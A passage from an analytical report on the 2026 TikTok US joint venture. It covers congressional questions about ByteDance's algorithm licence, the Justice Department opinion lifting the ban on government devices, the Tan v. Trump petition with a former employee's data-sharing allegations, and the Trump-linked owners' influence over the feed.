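Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat who had opposed the divestiture law, wrote to Presser on 29 May 2026 (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). He asked whether the joint venture would retrain the whole engine or only parts of it, which data it would use and when it would finish. He also asked whether ByteDance had handed over the code once or would continue to oversee it, and whether any user data would flow back. He set a deadline of 18 June for the answers.

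The question about the licence also matters legally, because the divestiture law bars cooperation on the algorithm. If ByteDance delivered a copy of the code and had no further role, the joint venture could argue that the two companies no longer cooperate. That argument would be much harder if ByteDance's engineers still write the updates.

Updates also create a problem. Markey imagined ByteDance disguising a malicious change as an urgent security fix, so that the joint venture would have to release it immediately or leave users exposed while reviewers studied it. The dilemma is real but probably less severe than he suggested, because security fixes usually change few lines of code and reviewers can compare them with the version they already approved. A large update that mixed a fix with other changes would be more dangerous.

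### How the design compares with Project Texas

Nicholas Gordon of Fortune wrote that the new arrangement "looks a lot like" a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier (*Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, 2026). The table compares the joint venture with the security agreement of August 2022, which officials rejected and TikTok partly carried out as Project Texas.

| | 2022 draft agreement | 2026 joint venture |
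|---|---|---|
| Owner of the company guarding US data | ByteDance, through TikTok Inc. | Outside investors, with 19.9% for ByteDance |
| ByteDance's seats on that company's board | None | One of seven |
| Location of US user data | Oracle's cloud | Oracle's cloud |
| ByteDance's access to protected data | Only under protocols the government approved | No direct access, according to the joint venture |
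| Source of the engine's code | ByteDance | ByteDance, under licence |
| Training of the engine | By the US subsidiary | By the joint venture |
| Review of the code | Oracle and a separate inspector | The joint venture, with a role for Oracle |

One of David Newman's main objections to the draft was that a subsidiary could not be expected to resist its parent. The change of ownership addresses that objection because ByteDance, with a 19.9% stake, cannot replace the joint venture's board.

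His objection that nobody could fully review the code still applies, because the change of owners did not reduce the amount of code. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a think tank that favours a tough policy towards China, warned that ByteDance's control of the source code might let the company manipulate what Americans see.

In some respects the government has less power than the draft would have given it. As quoted by the Justice Department, the safeguards the joint venture described to the White House do not let officials approve directors or order a shutdown. The government can still enforce the divestiture law, but Trump would first have to abandon his determination that the sale complied with it.

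### The return to government phones

Congress banned TikTok from federal devices in December 2022. The ban covers "TikTok or any successor application" from ByteDance or "an entity owned by ByteDance Limited". On 16 July 2026, T. Elliot Gaiser, an assistant attorney general, concluded that the ban no longer applied to the US app. He gave his reasons in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a formal opinion for the White House.

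Gaiser concluded that ByteDance's 19.9% stake did not mean it "owned" the joint venture, because the word referred to a controlling stake. He argued that people do not normally say someone with a few Meta shares owns Meta, and that the 2024 divestiture law allows foreign stakes below 20%. He added that Congress wanted to keep federal data from China, and that a minority shareholder could not overturn the board's security rules.

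He acknowledged that the device ban has no exception for a sale, and that Congress may have wanted a stricter rule for government phones than for everyone else's. He thought the two laws could be read either way on this point, but that their common purpose still favoured his reading.

To show that ownership implies control, Gaiser quoted a court's remark that a reasonable person could think a company's "largest shareholder" owns or controls it. That remark fits his conclusion poorly, because ByteDance is the joint venture's largest shareholder. He avoided this problem by treating Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX as a group with a combined 45%. He also described the joint venture as "wholly controlled by American interests", although MGX is Emirati.

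Gaiser reasoned that ByteDance had not "developed" the current app because the joint venture was retraining the algorithm, the app's most important component. He did not discuss the licence. He wrote in the opinion's summary that the joint venture "has revised" the algorithm, but the company's lawyer had described the retraining as still under way.

Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* objected that the US app was plainly a "successor", since users never had to download a new one. Gaiser had compared the situation to a copycat app or a new company that reused TikTok's name. Neither comparison fits well, because the joint venture took over an existing service with its users and code.

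Gaiser relied for his facts on a letter of 6 March 2026 from AnnaLou Tirol, the joint venture's general counsel. She wrote that outside cybersecurity experts audit its data protections, and that it prohibits ByteDance's systems and staff from "directly accessing or retrieving" data in the secure US environment. Gaiser described no independent check of these statements, although he acknowledged that his reading of the law could be open to question if the facts were different. In 2023, officials had refused to rely on ByteDance's written promises. They may have had good reason to trust a company with new owners more, but Tirol's letter is still the company's own description of its practices.

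The White House budget director, Russell Vought, lifted the ban on 10 August, giving no reason except Gaiser's opinion (*Rescission of M-23-13*, 2026). Most of Trump's cabinet had already planned to open TikTok accounts on 21 July (*DOJ clears TikTok for federal employees as Trump Cabinet joins app*, 2026). Agencies may still ban the app, for instance to keep employees productive, and congressional staff remain under separate bans (*TikTok Unbanned On Government Phones Despite Security Concerns*, 2026).

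The Chinese state newspaper China Daily, in *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026), quoted experts who argued that the reversal showed the restrictions had depended largely on ownership and geopolitics. But the US government had said from the start that ownership was the problem, so the reversal would discredit its security case only if the sale left ByteDance with the same control as before.

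### Tan v. Trump and the anonymous employee

Two software engineers in California, Zhaocheng Anthony Tan and Garrett Reid, challenged the sale in the D.C. Circuit on 5 March 2026. They want the court to declare that the sale broke the divestiture law and to order the attorney general to investigate. About two weeks later, a former ByteDance employee approached their lawyer, Brendan Ballou. Ballou described the man's account in an amended petition, attached to *Procedural Motions*, and asked the court to let the man sue as "John Doe" because he has close relatives in China.

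Some of the ties Ballou listed are on the public record, including ByteDance's licence, its commercial business in the United States and Chew's board seat. Anyone could also check his statement that Apple's and Google's app stores named TikTok Pte. Ltd., a ByteDance subsidiary, as the app's publisher. He added that the app had the same identification number in Apple's US store as in several other countries, including Serbia and Pakistan. The shared number shows that the joint venture had not released its own app. The two companies could still have kept their data separate, since one app can send an American's records to Oracle's cloud and a Serbian's somewhere else.

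The allegations about how the companies work together are harder to check:

- The joint venture has too few engineers and depends on ByteDance's staff to maintain and develop the app.
- It uses ByteDance's lawyers and human resources staff, and ByteDance's software for collaboration and expenses.
- Its data scientists are mostly new, so they write searches of American user data with the help of ByteDance staff, some of them in China. The results often go back to ByteDance for testing and debugging.
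- The two companies jointly approved new features, including the collection of precise GPS locations.

TikTok's own statements make the first two more plausible. When it challenged the divestiture law in May 2024, it told the same court that new engineers would need years to learn its code and would need ByteDance software tools, "which the Act prohibits". Twenty months later, the joint venture took over. Either TikTok had exaggerated the difficulty, or the new company probably still needed ByteDance's help.

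The third allegation is the most important for security, but it is narrower than some of Ballou's conclusions. He described the data ByteDance receives as "aggregated", meaning totals such as the number of people in each state who tapped on an advertisement. Ballou wrote that ByteDance could obtain Reid's name and viewing history, but totals normally would not reveal these, although they can expose individuals if the groups are very small. The rejected 2022 agreement would have allowed ByteDance some totals of this kind, but the divestiture law rules out any agreement to share data.

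Tirol's letter does not directly contradict Doe. If a joint venture employee runs a search and sends the result to Beijing, nobody at ByteDance has "directly" retrieved anything from the secure environment.

Doe may know the systems well, and he has taken a risk by coming forward. But his sworn affidavit covers only his background and his fear of retaliation, so the allegations about data rest on a petition that his lawyer signed. He had left ByteDance by the time he contacted Ballou, so he could have seen at most about eight weeks of the joint venture's operations. He also lost his job and holds ByteDance stock, which he argues the cheap sale made less valuable.

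The petition appears to contain at least one mistake. Ballou wrote that ByteDance employees had used TikTok's GPS feature to track journalists and that the company then dropped the feature. ByteDance's auditors had used IP addresses, and according to TikTok, the last US version that could collect GPS data was two years old by then. The mistake may be Ballou's rather than Doe's, but it is a reason to be cautious about the petition's details.

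If Doe is right, employees in China still received some information about American users after the sale. He does not allege that anyone misused it. Ballou suggests that the Chinese government could obtain it, but this is an inference from Chinese law, as it was in 2020.

By April 2026 the government had told Ballou it would ask the judges to dismiss the case. It did not oppose adding Doe's account, but it objected to Ballou's plan to submit evidence before the judges ruled on dismissal. It also argued that a challenge to "presidential determinations made through an interagency process" might need different procedures from TikTok's own case. These positions did not address whether Doe's allegations were true.

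The judges could dismiss the case without deciding that question. Tan and Reid say the sale hurt them as shareholders in Alphabet and Meta, TikTok's competitors, but the price changes they cite are mostly below 1% and could have many causes. The law also gives challengers only 90 days to contest a determination. Trump made his determination in September 2025, more than five months before Tan and Reid sued. But it was to take effect only once the parties had signed the final agreements, so Ballou treats the January announcement as the decisive act.

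### The new owners and the feed

The sale also gave influence over the feed to investors with ties to Trump. The petition lists several:

- Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, hosted a fundraiser for Trump that cost $100,000 a person.
- MGX made a $2 billion investment using a cryptocurrency from the Trump family's business.
- Jeff Yass, Susquehanna's founder, gave $16 million to a political group supporting Trump.
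- William Ford, General Atlantic's chief executive, gave $1.25 million to the same group.

The buyers paid about $14 billion. Frank McCourt, a businessman whose group had no such ties according to the petition, had offered $20 billion. His team said Vice President Vance's office refused to consider its bid. That account comes from a losing bidder, but the government has not publicly explained why the lower offer was better for security.

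New America's *Trump’s TikTok Deal Is Less About Security, and More About Consolidating Power* argued for rules that would apply to every platform, regardless of company or country. Kelley Cotter, who studies social media algorithms at Pennsylvania State University, suggested that the American owners might change the algorithm or the content rules. She recalled that Republican lawmakers had complained about the visibility of Palestinian hashtags, according to *TikTok may become more right-wing as China signals approval for US sale*. Bloomberg Government's *TikTok US Adds New Trio of Trump-Linked Lobbyists From Valcour* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the joint venture hired lobbyists who had worked in Trump's first administration. Large companies often hire lobbyists with ties to whoever is in power, so this is weak evidence about the feed.

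Users noticed changes soon after the sale. Some could not search for certain topics, some saw videos with no recorded views, and some received a stream of Russian videos. The joint venture blamed an outage at an Oracle data centre. An outage explains the Russian videos and missing view counts better than political interference does, since neither would obviously help Trump. The failed searches are more ambiguous, and the petition does not show whether they affected one political side more than the other.

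The audit by Pecher and colleagues found a drift to the left, but it ended in January 2026, the month the joint venture took over, so it does not settle the matter either. A useful test would compare feeds from before the sale with feeds recorded months after it.

The evidence of a tilt by the new owners is therefore even thinner than the evidence against ByteDance, though critics can make the same kind of argument from motive and opportunity. The legal position is different, because American owners may generally favour whichever opinions they like, but the First Amendment would prevent the US government from secretly directing them. The courts or Congress would have to stop such an arrangement, since the administration would have little reason to investigate itself.
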